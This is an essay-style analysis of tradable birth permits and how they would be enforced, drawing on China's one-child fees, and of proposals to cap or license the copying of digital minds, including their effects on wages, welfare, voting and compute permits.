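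Some exchanges involve no money. Satz describes a chain of kidney transplants that linked 60 people, in which donors gave organs on behalf of people they loved and nobody could get a kidney by being rich. Similarly, people could return permits they did not want, and the government could give them away by lottery, which would treat rich and poor alike. In the version of the example with a fifth couple, E wanted only one child and would return a spare permit, but D would not return one without payment, so only one of A and B could have a third child. In a market, D would have sold a permit, and both A and B could have had a third child.

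Sandel himself separates whether a sale is wrong from whether the law should forbid it. He finds it hard to condemn Thomas Hicks, a doctor in Georgia who sold about 200 babies between 1951 and 1965, because Hicks persuaded some young women to continue their pregnancies and found couples who wanted the babies. If even selling babies can be excusable, then any corruption of parenthood by a permit market is one harm to weigh against what couples like A gain from the market.

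### Who should pay for children?

People who dislike the sale of the right to have a child may still think parents should pay for what their children cost others. Olsaretti, in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, observes that theorists of equality generally take the number of people as given. Once parents can add to that number, somebody has to give the new children their fair share.

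Elford collects several arguments for making parents provide their children's share of resources. Eric Rakowski thought it unjust to make everyone else share their resources with new children, because particular people are responsible for those children's existence. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams likewise hold that a child's share should ideally come out of its parents' share.

Casal and Williams's position could justify charging parents the price of a permit, provided the cap is right. Each child costs its parents that price, whether they buy a permit or use one they could have sold, and people without children gain the most. But if the cap is too tight, parents pay more than they owe. Casal and Williams also allow for the benefits that children bring to other people, so if Caplan is right that these exceed the costs, parents owe nothing.

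Vallentyne argues more specifically that parents owe compensation if their child starts life with such poor prospects that other people have to give the child more help, or lose help they would have received themselves. He defends this with an extreme case: without such a duty, somebody could use cloning to create millions of people with lives barely worth living, and everyone else would become poor supporting them.

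This supports a charge that, unlike the price of a permit, depends on the child's prospects. A child with good prospects creates no such cost, so its parents would owe nothing on this account, while the parents of a badly disadvantaged child might owe a great deal.

Vallentyne recognises that his rule seems harsh on the poor. He replies that people who became poor through their own choices, after an equal start, can fairly bear the burden, and that society owes extra help to those who started with less. This reply is reasonable only where society gives that help. Elford notes that the debate assumes an otherwise just distribution of wealth, so these theories do not show that poor parents should pay for permits in today's unequal societies.

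Elford also denies that fairness alone requires parents to pay. Many egalitarians think it unfair for people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own, and taxpayers without children may seem to be in that position. Elford imagines that Melody plays jazz and her neighbour Matilda likes country music, and each dislikes hearing the other's music. If only Melody plays, Matilda is worse off, but she could have played her own music and been equally well off. In the same way, he argues, people who had an equal opportunity to become parents and chose not to cannot complain of unfairness merely because they must share the costs of other people's children.

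To justify a charge, someone has to explain which burdens people should bear for their own choices. Olsaretti calls this a principle of stakes. Elford borrows her example of a motorcyclist who crashes through reckless riding. The rider's recklessness may justify placing some burden on her, but it does not settle whether she should pay for her treatment or be left injured at the roadside. Similarly, knowing that parents chose to have a child does not settle what they owe.

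Elford suggests that who should bear the costs of a choice may depend on whether choices of that kind usually benefit society. A firefighter should not have to pay for her injuries just because she chose a dangerous job. If having children also usually benefits society, parents should not bear all the costs. The comparison gives less support to a couple who want a child beyond a justified cap, because the government has already shown that further births would do more harm than good.

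A charge might even create unfairness. Elford imagines Jennifer, who has an overwhelming desire for children, and Kayla, who has no such desire and whose pleasures are much cheaper. If equality means giving people similar chances to satisfy desires they did not choose, society may have to help Jennifer pay for her children, whereas a permit price would add to her costs.

In his reply to childless taxpayers, he also assumes that they could have become parents. Infertile people could not, so they have a legitimate complaint if they must pay for other people's children. Under a permit scheme, though, they could sell their allotment, and the money would partly compensate them.

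## What happens when a child is born without a permit?

A child born without a permit has done nothing wrong and will need food, medical care and schooling for years. The state can punish only the parents, and most punishments also affect the child. A fine leaves the household with less money, and a prison sentence takes a parent away. The owner of a power station that emits a ton of sulphur dioxide without a permit also pays a fine, but the emission doesn't create anyone who needs care. An unlicensed copy of a digital mind might raise the same difficulty as the child.

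*Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction* discusses a different kind of licence, which people would have to earn by showing they were fit to be parents, but the possible penalties are much the same. Sterilisation violates people's rights over their own bodies, even if doctors can reverse it. Taking babies away at birth can traumatise the parents, and some pregnant women would probably avoid doctors for fear of discovery, endangering themselves and their babies. There might also be too few adoptive parents, so some children would grow up in institutions.

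Removing a child is even harder to defend under a permit scheme. An official who takes a baby from dangerous parents can at least claim to be protecting it, but parents without a permit may be excellent, and their baby would gain nothing from losing them. Fines are therefore the least bad penalty.

### How large must the fine be?

A fine makes it cheaper to obey the law than to break it if

chance of detection × fine > permit price

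Suppose a permit costs $20,000. If the authorities detect every unlicensed birth, any fine above $20,000 makes buying the permit the cheaper choice. With a $15,000 fine, a couple could save $5,000 by skipping the permit and paying the fine. If the authorities detect only half of unlicensed births, the fine must exceed $40,000, because couples will pay it only half the time. A $30,000 fine would cost them $15,000 on average, which is still less than the permit. Cautious people might obey anyway, while people who felt sure of escaping detection would ignore even a much larger fine.

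The condition also matters for couples who received their permits free. If the fine is weak, they could sell a permit for $20,000 and have the child anyway, so people who want small families would be tempted to break the rule as well as those who want large ones.

A weak fine also limits the price of permits. If having an unlicensed child costs $15,000 on average, few people will pay more than that for a permit. The price will fall to about $15,000, and births will exceed the cap. The scheme then works much like a tax of $15,000 per child, except that some parents pay twice that and others pay nothing.

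Raising the fine may not help much, because a larger fine gives parents more reason to hide the birth. Suppose the government raises it from $40,000 to $60,000, and the share of unlicensed births it detects falls from a half to a third. The average fine per unlicensed birth is still $20,000. In a country where nearly all women give birth in hospital, detection could be almost certain, but a mother could avoid it by staying away from hospitals and never registering the child, both of which would put the child at risk.

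### Parents who cannot pay and pregnancies nobody planned

A family with only $5,000 that the state can seize will lose no more than that, whether the fine is $40,000 or $400,000. If the authorities detect half of unlicensed births, its expected loss is $2,500, far less than the price of a permit. The family could even sell a permit for $20,000, spend the money and then have the child.

The state could take the fine out of the parents' wages instead. A $40,000 fine spread over 18 years is about $2,200 a year, which the family would pay throughout the child's upbringing. Or the state could pay people who sell a permit $2,000 a year for ten years, and stop paying if they have an unlicensed child. This would deter some of them, but it would also reduce a poor family's income just when it had a baby to feed. People who sold because they were behind with the rent would have to wait years for most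 of the money.

The deterrence condition also assumes that parents weigh the fine against the permit price before they conceive. Lianos, who proposed a world market in half-child shares, accepts that some women will become pregnant unintentionally after selling their shares. A woman might sell a permit at 25, spend the money on a training course, and become pregnant at 32 while using contraception. The fine might have made her more careful, but once she is pregnant it can affect only her later decisions. If she can't afford a permit, she must choose between an abortion, a debt and hiding the birth. A fine large enough to deter other people puts more pressure on her to have an abortion she may not want.

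Abegão reports that Fung, who designed a scheme linking births to deaths, recognised part of this problem. Fung thought birth control would have to be widely available to reduce abortions of unlicensed pregnancies. But he expected enforcement to be very expensive, and he did not say who would pay for the contraception, which would sometimes fail even if it were free.

A government could give mothers a year after the birth to buy a permit at the market price, with no fine. This would spare them a desperate search for one during pregnancy, though it would not help those who could not afford one. The grace period would work only if officials detected almost every birth. Otherwise, couples could wait and buy a permit only if someone noticed the child.

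### Buying permits to make up for unlicensed births

Heer wanted the government to buy permits partly to keep births within the cap when some people broke the law. According to de la Croix and Gosseries, it would buy enough to match the number of unlicensed births, so 50 such births would require it to buy 500 deci-children. At $2,000 each, or $20,000 a child, this would cost the government $1 million.

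Fines could cover this cost. If the authorities detected 25 of the 50 births and each family paid $40,000, the fines would raise the full $1 million. Any fine large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition also raises enough to replace the permits, provided the parents can pay it. If the 25 families could pay only $5,000 each, the fines would raise $125,000, and taxpayers would have to pay the other $875,000.

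The government would also have to know how many births it had failed to detect. A census or school enrolment figures might provide an estimate, but only years later. The purchases could also raise the permit price, which would require a larger fine. If the price rose from $20,000 to $22,000 and half of unlicensed births escaped detection, the fine would have to exceed $44,000. Some couples who had been saving for a permit could no longer afford one, so law-abiding couples would in effect give up children to make room for the unlicensed ones. Heer's purchases would protect the cap, but they would not help a child whose parents are paying a fine.

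### Fines, persuasion and a world market

Lianos expects people to break the rules often, at least at first, and admits there is no easy remedy. He suggests fines and other administrative measures, along with information about overpopulation and appeals to conscience. Yet he objects to a tax on extra children partly because it would discriminate against the poor. His fines would too, and they would have to be larger than the price of the shares that poor couples could not afford.

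*Foundations of Federal Fertility Policy* (Blumstein, 1974) uses the example of a family that wants four children to show why persuasion can fail. If everyone else keeps to an average of two, this family gets all the benefits of a stable population and still has its four children. The parents may sincerely support the limit and still have good reason to break it. Convincing them that the world is overpopulated would not remove that reason, although they might feel worse about breaking the limit.

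In a world market, some governments might also fail to enforce the rules. Suppose people in one country sell a million of Lianos's shares abroad, which allows 500,000 births elsewhere. If the sellers then have 500,000 children without the shares to cover them, the world exceeds its cap by that number. Lianos hopes that money from selling shares will persuade reluctant countries to join. But their governments might welcome the money and still see little reason to punish voters for having children.

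De la Croix and Gosseries avoid these problems by assuming that fines are high enough to deter everyone. In a footnote, citing the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they add that the fines must not affect the children, who would otherwise suffer for something they weren't responsible for. These two requirements are compatible in their model because nobody breaks the law and so nobody pays a fine, but they conflict as soon as one family has to pay.

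The model's formulas show the conflict. Parents who pay for some of their children's schooling spend about 6 cents less on it for every dollar the state fines them. The other 94 cents come out of the parents' own consumption, but only because children in the model need no food, clothes or housing. In a real family, the child would bear much more of the cost.

One way to spare the child would be to collect the fine from the parents' pensions once the child had grown up. But a deduction from a pension forty years away would do little to deter a couple aged 25, and the child might end up supporting them in old age.

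### China's fees for unplanned births

China charged parents for births outside its family-planning rules, which limited most couples to one child. AsiaNews (2016) puts the fee at three to six times a household's annual income per person. For a family of four earning 40,000 yuan a year, or 10,000 yuan each, the fee would be 30,000 to 60,000 yuan, or nine to eighteen months of the family's income. China Daily (2015) described a couple who had separated before their baby was born and were asking for donations of 40,000 yuan ($6,440) to pay the fee. The mother also had to supply medical proof of who the father was.

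Linking the fee to income made it less unequal, but a permit scheme could not easily copy this. Suppose a family has $4,000 a year per person and a permit costs $20,000. A fee at China's highest rate, six times income, would be $24,000, which would deter the family only if detection was very likely. If the authorities detected half of unlicensed births, the fee would have to be more than ten times the family's income per person.

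Many Chinese families hid their children instead of paying. Caixin's *Going the Last Mile on Hukou Reform* (2016) cites a 2010 survey which suggested that at least 13 million people, about 1% of the population, had no household registration, or *hukou*. A government commission found that 60% of the unregistered, which would be nearly 8 million people, were born in breach of the one-child rule. Radio Free Asia's *Plan to Register 13 Million 'Unofficial' Chinese Sparks Doubts* lists other reasons, such as abandonment or missing documents. The true total may have been higher, since parents who hid a child from the police also had reason to hide it from census takers.

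These children suffered for their parents' decision. Without a *hukou*, they generally could not go to school, get health care or obtain housing, according to The Star's *Chinese media says birth discrimination must end* (2015). It quotes an editorial in China's state press calling them "innocent of any wrongdoing".

Refusing to register a child because the parents had not paid was illegal, as The Diplomat's *China's Hidden Children* (2015) points out. The central government had forbidden it in 1988, but provinces had considerable freedom and some ignored the rule, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *As China ends one-child policy, illegally born kids ask*. So whether a child could go to school depended partly on where the family lived. NDTV reported that a few local authorities said they would start registering children whose parents had not paid, but some families complained that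 earlier promises of reform had changed nothing. In December 2015 the government announced that everyone without a *hukou* could get one, though AsiaNews reported in 2016 that families who had broken the old rules still had to pay first.

Local officials used registration as leverage to collect the fee because parents badly wanted it for their children. A better government could register every child immediately and pursue the parents separately for the money. But if registering a child reveals to the authorities that the parents owe $40,000, some parents still won't do it. To protect these children, the government could promise never to use the register to find unlicensed births, but it would then detect fewer of them and find the fine harder to enforce.

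Fines can also corrupt the people who collect them. *Beyond the One-Child Policy*, a reply to the philosopher Sarah Conly, lists evasion and bribery among the results of China's policy, along with increasingly complicated exceptions and local governments that depended on income from fines. A local government that relies on fines has little reason to want everyone to obey. None of this shows how many births the fines prevented, because China also used forced abortions and sterilisations.

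### Does trading make the law easier to enforce?

Under a fixed quota, parents who want another child cannot legally have one, so they weigh the fine against how much they want the child. Couple A in the earlier example would pay up to $60,000 for the right to a third. If the authorities detected half of unlicensed births, only a fine of more than $120,000 would deter A. If A could buy a permit for $20,000, a fine just above $40,000 would make the permit the cheaper choice. This is a strong argument for trading, because a smaller fine does less harm to children whose parents have to pay it.

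The argument works only for couples who can afford a permit. Many working families in China could not pay the fee, so a permit at a similar price would not have given them a realistic way to obey the law.

Trading also creates a new reason to cheat. Under a quota of two, a couple who want two children can have them legally. If permits are tradable, the same couple could sell one permit for $20,000 and have the second child anyway. The temptation is greatest for couples with so little money that the fine hardly deters them, the same people Boulding hoped would gain from selling permits.

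Permit prices might also change people's attitudes. If Sandel is right that the daycare fee in Haifa removed parents' guilt about being late, a permit price might remove guilt about having a large family. If a permit is just something people buy, having a child without one may seem no worse than travelling without a ticket. This would matter most where officials miss half of unlicensed births, because the law then depends heavily on people's willingness to obey it. But people may be more willing to obey a law that offers them a legal way to have another child than one that forbids it. Nobody has tested either effect on births.

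A quota enforced by fines already has a price for anyone rich enough to pay them, so it is also doubtful that trading turns the prohibition into a price. China's fee was officially meant to help pay for the public services that extra children would use, which is how an economist would justify a tax. To stop the rich from buying their way past a quota, a government would need penalties they could not pay off, such as prison or sterilisation, and these harm families more than a fine does.

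An openly declared tax of $20,000 per child would at least be gentler on parents who had not planned a pregnancy. Under the permit scheme, they might be fined more than $40,000. Parents who could not pay the tax would be in debt, but they would not have broken the law by having the child. The government would still need to penalise evasion, and some parents would still have a reason to hide a birth.

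The reverse market that de la Croix and Gosseries designed to encourage births would remove that reason, because parents would want officials to count every child. People with fewer children than the target would be the ones tempted to cheat, because they would have to hand over exemptions at the usual age of menopause. The state could deduct what they owed from their pensions, and by then many of the children they did have would have grown up.

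## Why might a society limit the copying of digital minds?

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden waste into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Some people would make far more children than they could support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Societies that now leave family size to parents would probably restrict it. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or the state might issue reproductive permits "on a quota basis". If such rules would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce that fast, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

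That phrase about permits is the closest Shulman and Bostrom come to Boulding's scheme, but they do not discuss whether anyone could sell a permit. Their paper circulated as a draft in 2020, and Oxford University Press published it in 2021 in the collection *Rethinking Moral Status*.

### How fast could copies multiply?

The human population grew fastest in the 1960s, at a rate that would double it in about 35 years. Thirty doublings at that rate would take more than a thousand years. If a digital mind copied itself once a day, and every copy did the same, there would be more than a billion of them after thirty days.

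Digital minds could be copied faster than anyone could build computers to run them, so hardware would slow the population's growth. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that the population would keep growing as long as the minds earned enough to pay for more machines, until energy or some other natural resource ran short.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts how quickly digital minds' combined capacity to benefit or suffer might grow. They counted only computer systems capable of subjective experience, and told the experts to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were that this capacity would match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, and a trillion within ten. Some experts expected much slower growth, and the average answer for a billion was 89 years, even excluding those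 who said it would never happen. The survey probably attracted people who already took digital minds seriously.

Shiller thinks demand is more likely than hardware to limit the number of digital minds. He expects most to be companions, assistants and game characters, and each human will want only so many of these. If he is right, a generous cap might have no effect, just as Boulding's permits would have none in present-day Singapore. But demand for digital office workers or simulation participants need not depend on how many humans there are.

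### What copying does to wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) considers the effects of copying "uploads", his term for emulated human brains. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who does not mind whether there are more lawyers like her. A lender offers to buy a computer for a copy of her, which would repay the loan out of its fees. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on what was left, and she keeps agreeing until fees fall too low for that. A few such lawyers would be enough to bring down all contract lawyers' fees, and a large fraction of them could end up being copies of one person.

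A hypothetical economy shows how far wages could fall. It has one million humans and a fixed supply of land and energy. Copies can do any job a human can, and each costs $1,000 a year to run. A hundred times as many workers produce only ten times as much output, because they share the same land and energy. Half of all output goes to workers as wages, and half goes to the owners of the land and energy, who are all human.

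| | No copies | 99 million copies | About 2.5 billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output per year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Wage of each worker, human or copy | $50,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Average human's income from land and energy | $50,000 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |

Copying stops in the last column because another copy would earn less than it cost to run. A human who needed $10,000 a year for food and housing could not live on the wage at that point. Shulman and Bostrom add that older digital minds might not be able to live on it either, if newer ones did the same work on less hardware.

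*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) reaches a more extreme result, in a model where human wages fall towards zero as AI capital grows without limit. This is not inevitable, because more machines can raise the wages of people who do work that the machines need but cannot do. Wages fall to the cost of running a copy only in jobs that a copy can do as well as a person. Hanson expected cleaners to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early uploads would have no ordinary body.

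The running cost is uncertain too. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that running a digital mind will be cheaper than keeping a human alive. They rely mainly on the long fall in the price of computing. If a capable mind cost $30,000 a year to run, copying could not push wages below that amount, which most humans could live on.

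### Why benefits might never be enough

People whose wages had collapsed would need support, and a common proposal is a basic income. Suppose the government in the example taxes the owners of land and energy, raising an amount equal to a fifth of total output, and divides the money equally among everyone. Before any copying, each human receives $20,000.

If copies can claim as well, each payment helps cover the cost of running another copy, so copying continues beyond 2.5 billion. It stops at about 4.9 billion humans and copies, each with a wage of $714 and a payment of $286, or $1,000 in total. The government then pays out $1.4 trillion a year, but no copy has more to live on than it would have had without the payments. Shulman and Bostrom call claims like these "effectively insatiable".

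Human families could in theory have enough children to overwhelm a welfare state, but it would take them many generations. Bostrom and Shulman argue in their *Propositions* that digital minds, which could multiply much faster, would force a society with a universal safety net to regulate reproduction in the short run.

The government could instead pay humans more because they need more. Disabled people in many countries receive benefits that other people do not (an example from the list of objections to Shulman and Bostrom), and few people consider this unfair. In the example, paying each of the million humans $20,000 would cost $20 billion, or 0.4% of output once there are 2.5 billion copies. Copying would make it easier to support humans if the government could refuse to support copies on the same terms.

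That refusal is harder to defend if copies have interests. A copy that could not earn its $1,000 might be switched off, so its need would be as urgent as any human's. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status would be like favouring one race over another.

The bond they suggest would avoid the problem without limiting the number of copies. Anyone making a copy would first have to set aside enough money to run it, much as Vallentyne would make parents bear the costs they impose on others. If creators reliably paid, the cost of public support would be a weak reason for a cap. But a creator might underestimate how long a copy would want to live, and a mind that does not age could use up the money in any bond.

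### Copies that vote

If digital copies could vote, a party that expected to lose an election by 100,000 votes could order 100,001 loyal copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate the creation of such minds or give up one person, one vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that if each AI instance had a vote, most political power would go to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

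Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicated themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. This would remove the incentive to make copies to win elections. But copies can lead very different lives. After twenty years, a thousand of them might disagree widely, yet each would still have only a thousandth of a vote. Vote sharing also fails for newly designed minds, which have no original voter to share with.

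A cap would have to be very tight to protect elections by itself. In a country with ten million human voters, even 200,000 loyal copies could decide a close election. Changing the voting rules therefore seems more promising than limiting copies, though any change that left copies with less than a full vote would be hard to justify to them.

### Minds made for profit

Most parents love their children and want them to have good lives. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a company making digital minds for profit may have no such feelings, and they want rules to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough. (They first drafted the *Propositions* in 2020, and the 2023 version lists it as forthcoming in the *Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art* in 2025.)

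They do not think a mind's consent is enough protection. A company could design a mind to agree to almost anything, or search for one unusually compliant individual and copy it millions of times, creating a huge underclass that never complained. Hanson's lawyer example shows how this could happen without any deliberate cruelty, because the minds willing to work for the least multiply.

Theft of copies could be even worse. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, describes a similar danger if server owners are allowed to run a copy of anyone and treat it however they like.

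A cap on copying would reduce the number of mistreated minds but do nothing for the copies it allowed. Minimum standards of treatment would help those copies directly. The best argument for adding a cap is that officials can check the treatment of a million minds more easily than that of a billion.

Companies would also have a reason to delete copies often. Shulman and Bostrom note that a new edition can replace an old mind immediately, so very large numbers of digital minds might have short lives when they could have had long ones. A cap on running copies could make this worse, since deleting an old copy would make room for a new one. Karnofsky suggests a gentler alternative, in which temporary copies would retire after finishing their work to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to save money, though they would still count towards the cap.

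### Hanson's case against restrictions

Hanson predicted most of these effects and still opposed restrictions on copying. He argued that wages would fall but total wealth would rise, so it would be possible to make almost everyone better off. In the invented economy, the average human's total income rises from $100,000 to about $2.5 million. Hanson advised people to prepare by owning shares and property, and by exchanging part of their future wages for other investments.

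The average does not show what happens to people who own nothing, whose income falls from $50,000 to $1,000. Hanson recognised that many people would fail to diversify and would then ask politicians for help. If politicians had to act, he wanted a tax on uploads and copies instead of a ban, with the money going to those who would otherwise lose. He noted that, counting each copy separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. In the example, a tax on land and energy would be much fairer.

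A limit on copying could prevent enormous economic growth. Hanson expects an economy of copied minds to double at least every month, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his later book *The Age of Em*. The human economy doubles about every 15 years. An economy that doubled every month for two years would become nearly 17 million times larger. Hanson's estimate is highly speculative, but even a far smaller gain could pay for generous support for humans.

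Hanson also thought that bans would fail. Without a world government or a strong treaty, some other country would develop uploads, and even with either of these, people might copy uploads in secret. Computers would keep getting cheaper during a ban, so when copying began it would spread more suddenly, and the first few uploads would have an even bigger advantage over everyone else. This is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against a cap that starts low and rises every year, because such a cap would let copying begin early and spread gradually.

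In 2006 Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes argued about this by email. Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson replied that he was making a forecast, and that keeping uploads' wages high would take population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today". Hughes was willing to limit reproduction because he thought reproductive rights had to be balanced against other rights. He also wanted minimum wages and other labour laws.

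Hanson answered that if such laws raised wages much, they would prevent most uploads from existing, and Hughes agreed. A minimum wage of $5,000 in the example would limit the workforce to 100 million, as would a cap of 99 million copies. The main difference is that the copies would keep the extra $4,000 each, whereas under a cap it could go to the licence holders.

### Is it better to have more good lives?

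Hanson thought preventing those uploads was a loss, because he agreed with Caplan that existence benefits anyone whose life is worth living. Hughes replied that people who might exist have no rights, and that nobody is obliged to create them.

Hughes asked whether Hanson's view led to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, which is that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of much happier people. In the example, it could mean preferring 2.5 billion copies on $1,000 each to 99 million on $5,000 each. Hanson said the conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him, but he did not think the loss of possible lives had to settle the question.

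Shulman and Bostrom write that someone who greatly values new good lives might think it a catastrophe not to create vast numbers of happy digital minds. Other philosophers agree with Hughes that there is no duty to create happy minds, but see a strong duty not to create miserable ones. They would want a very strict limit if copies were likely to suffer. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good.

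Because these views are so far apart, Shulman and Bostrom look for a compromise. They compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to the digital minds that benefit most from them, or 0.01% to humans and the rest to those digital minds. They suggest that in an astronomically rich economy, the third option could be almost ideal for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, and still at least 90% as good for humans as having everything. The 90% figure is little more than a guess, but if it is roughly right, humans should care more about securing a share of the resources than about how many copies use the rest.

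### If the copies have no interests

Many people think that present AI systems have no interests. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out one version of the argument: only something with well-being can have rights, AI is not conscious, and so AI has no rights. One reply it gives is that nobody is sure that AI systems are not conscious, so it might be wise to grant them some rights just in case. Another is that they could have rights for other people's benefit, as companies do.

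*Artificial Persons* uses John Rawls's political idea of a person as someone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. It argues that an AI could in principle have both without feeling anything. A society that accepted this could not dismiss a copy's objections to a limit on copying just by showing that the copy was unconscious.

If the copies have no interests, there is no reason to give them votes or benefits, but they would still affect human wages. A flaw in one copy would also still risk being present in all of them, so ten thousand copies could make the same dangerous mistake at once. A government could treat these dangers like other industrial hazards, and a tax on computing or a safety test might be more useful than a limit on the number of copies.

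### Ten thousand agents and no legal limit

Companies already run many instances of one AI model at will. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an internal AI system had solved a problem about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours. One agent working nonstop would have needed about a century to work that many hours.

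OpenAI needed computers and money for this, but it did not need a permit. No country appears to have a law that limits how many copies of an AI system its owner may run. Trade-secret law and licence terms can stop outsiders from copying a company's model, but they don't limit how many copies the company itself runs. Caviola and Saad noted in 2025 that the European Union's AI Act does not mention digital minds, and they knew of no government with a plan for them. The experts they surveyed were divided over whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, but leaned slightly in favour.

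Bostrom and Shulman thought it was too early to call for government regulation when so little was known. They did not expect regulation until AI came close to human-like personal assistants. AI has since advanced a great deal, but philosophers still disagree about whether it has interests.

Some recent legal proposals cover copying. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes requiring AI agents to register every agent they create, under rules on whether and how often they may create them. Banks, airlines and other businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The scheme would record each new agent but would not cap the total number.

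*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examines 627 legal clauses drafted by AI agents. One lets an agent spend at most 2% of its daily computing allowance on replicating itself. Anything beyond routine maintenance also needs approval from at least 70% of the agents responsible for resources. The 2% limit might allow many copies, because loading a stored mind onto another machine takes very little computing. The vote would be the main restriction, and it would let existing agents decide how many others may join them.

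## How would a market in copy licences work?

A government could limit copying by fixing the number of copies and letting people trade licences to make or run them, instead of letting existing agents vote on new ones. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits in passing, but nobody else seems to have published a scheme of this kind. The closest detailed proposals are for the computers that AI runs on, and most of the reasoning below extends those proposals and Boulding's.

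### Permits for chips and computing power

The most ambitious proposal is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Countries cap their production of robots and AI chips and auction tradable permits to build them. In 2032 a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The state pays the revenue to its citizens as a dividend. Most of them would need it, because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the scenario.

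Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, regard these permits as equivalent to a tax on robots and computers that pays for a basic income. In practice, the permit payment is harder to evade than the tax because a company must buy the permits before it builds anything.

But a limit on chips doesn't set a fixed limit on the number of digital minds. Suppose a country has a million chips and each copy needs ten, so it can run 100,000 copies. If better software lets each copy run on one chip, the country can run a million copies without any new permits.

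In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose limiting the use of computers instead of their construction. Every year, a government would give large AI companies free allowances for the power they use to run models for customers. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later. Training new models would be exempt. The aim is to reduce pollution and help smaller companies compete.

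In their model, more computing improves a company's AI, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The company chooses to use

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))<sup>1/(*k* + 1)</sup>

units of computing. Here *a* is the cost of a unit, *b* is the price of the allowance for it, and *k* describes how quickly performance improves with more computing. If *k* is 1, *a* is 0.01 and allowances are free, the company uses 10 units. If the allowance price is also 0.01, it uses about 7.1. As with birth permits, the price matters even to a company that received its allowances free.

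However, the proposed way of handing out allowances would weaken the limit. A company that did more computing would receive more allowances, adjusted for how much power the computing ought to need. A similar rule for copies would give more licences to whoever ran more copies, so the total could keep rising.

*Law at the Speed of AI* comes closer to regulating copies themselves. It would register every copy an agent makes and prevent a copy from having wider permissions than its maker. A master document for each collection of agents would set rules on replication and limits on what the collection may do in total. But each limit covers only one collection, so a country with many collections would need something else to cap the total number of copies.

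### Licences to create and licences to run

Boulding could limit the population by limiting births because everybody eventually dies. If 1,000 people are born on an island each year and live for 80 years on average, the population settles at 80,000. The general rule is

population = births per year × average length of life

A permit to build a chip works in a similar way, since chips wear out. But a digital mind can outlast its computer, because its owner can move it to a new one when the old one fails.

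Suppose a government issues 10,000 creation licences a year, each allowing its holder to make one copy. If owners keep every copy running, there will be 100,000 copies after ten years and a million after a century, and the number will keep growing. If owners delete each copy after a week, only about 190 will be running on average. The government controls how many copies are made each year, but the number running also depends on how long owners decide to keep them.

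To keep the number of copies steady, a government needs running licences, which an owner must hold for as long as a copy runs. If it issues 500,000 of them, no more than 500,000 copies can legally run at once, however long each one lasts. An owner who stops a copy can use its licence for another or sell it.

Creation licences and running licences have very different effects on short-lived copies. In his debate with Hanson, Hughes brought up David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which people send out copies of themselves that last only 48 hours. Keeping one such copy at work all year, with a new copy replacing the old one every 48 hours, would take about 183 creation licences but only one running licence.

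Karnofsky imagines digital people copying themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then keeping and multiplying the most successful version. A week-long trial with 100 copies would use up 100 creation licences. With running licences, the same trial would cost about as much as keeping two copies for a year. Running licences are therefore better at controlling the number of minds, but they make it cheap to create minds and throw them away.

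### What would a licence cost?

Most parents today want children for their own sake and expect to lose money on them, whereas a firm usually wants a copy for what it will earn. Children used to be more like copies in this respect. Hughes remarked that laws sending them to school instead of to work in fields and factories turned them from exploitable labour into "luxury consumables".

Some buyers would have motives other than profit. A company that rented out virtual friends, which Shiller expects to be common, would still bid according to what its customers paid. But a customer who had talked to the same friend for ten years might pay almost anything to keep it. A digital mind that wanted a copy of itself might also bid more like a parent than a firm.

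Where firms do most of the bidding, borrowing solves a problem that arose with births. Couple A could not buy a permit if they had only $15,000, however much they wanted a third child. A firm with no cash could borrow against what the copy was likely to earn. In a competitive market, the yearly price of a licence would therefore tend towards

what the last copy earns − what it costs to run

The price of a licence would equal what the least valuable licensed copy is worth to its owner. At a higher price the owner would lose money on that copy, and at a lower price another firm would outbid the owner.

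In an invented economy, the first copy does work worth almost $100,000 a year. Firms fill the most valuable jobs first, so every extra thousand copies reduce the value of the last one by $100. Running a copy costs $10,000 a year. Without a cap, firms add copies until there are 900,000, when the last one earns only its running cost. The government then caps the number of copies at 500,000.

| | No cap | Cap of 500,000 |
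|---|---|---|
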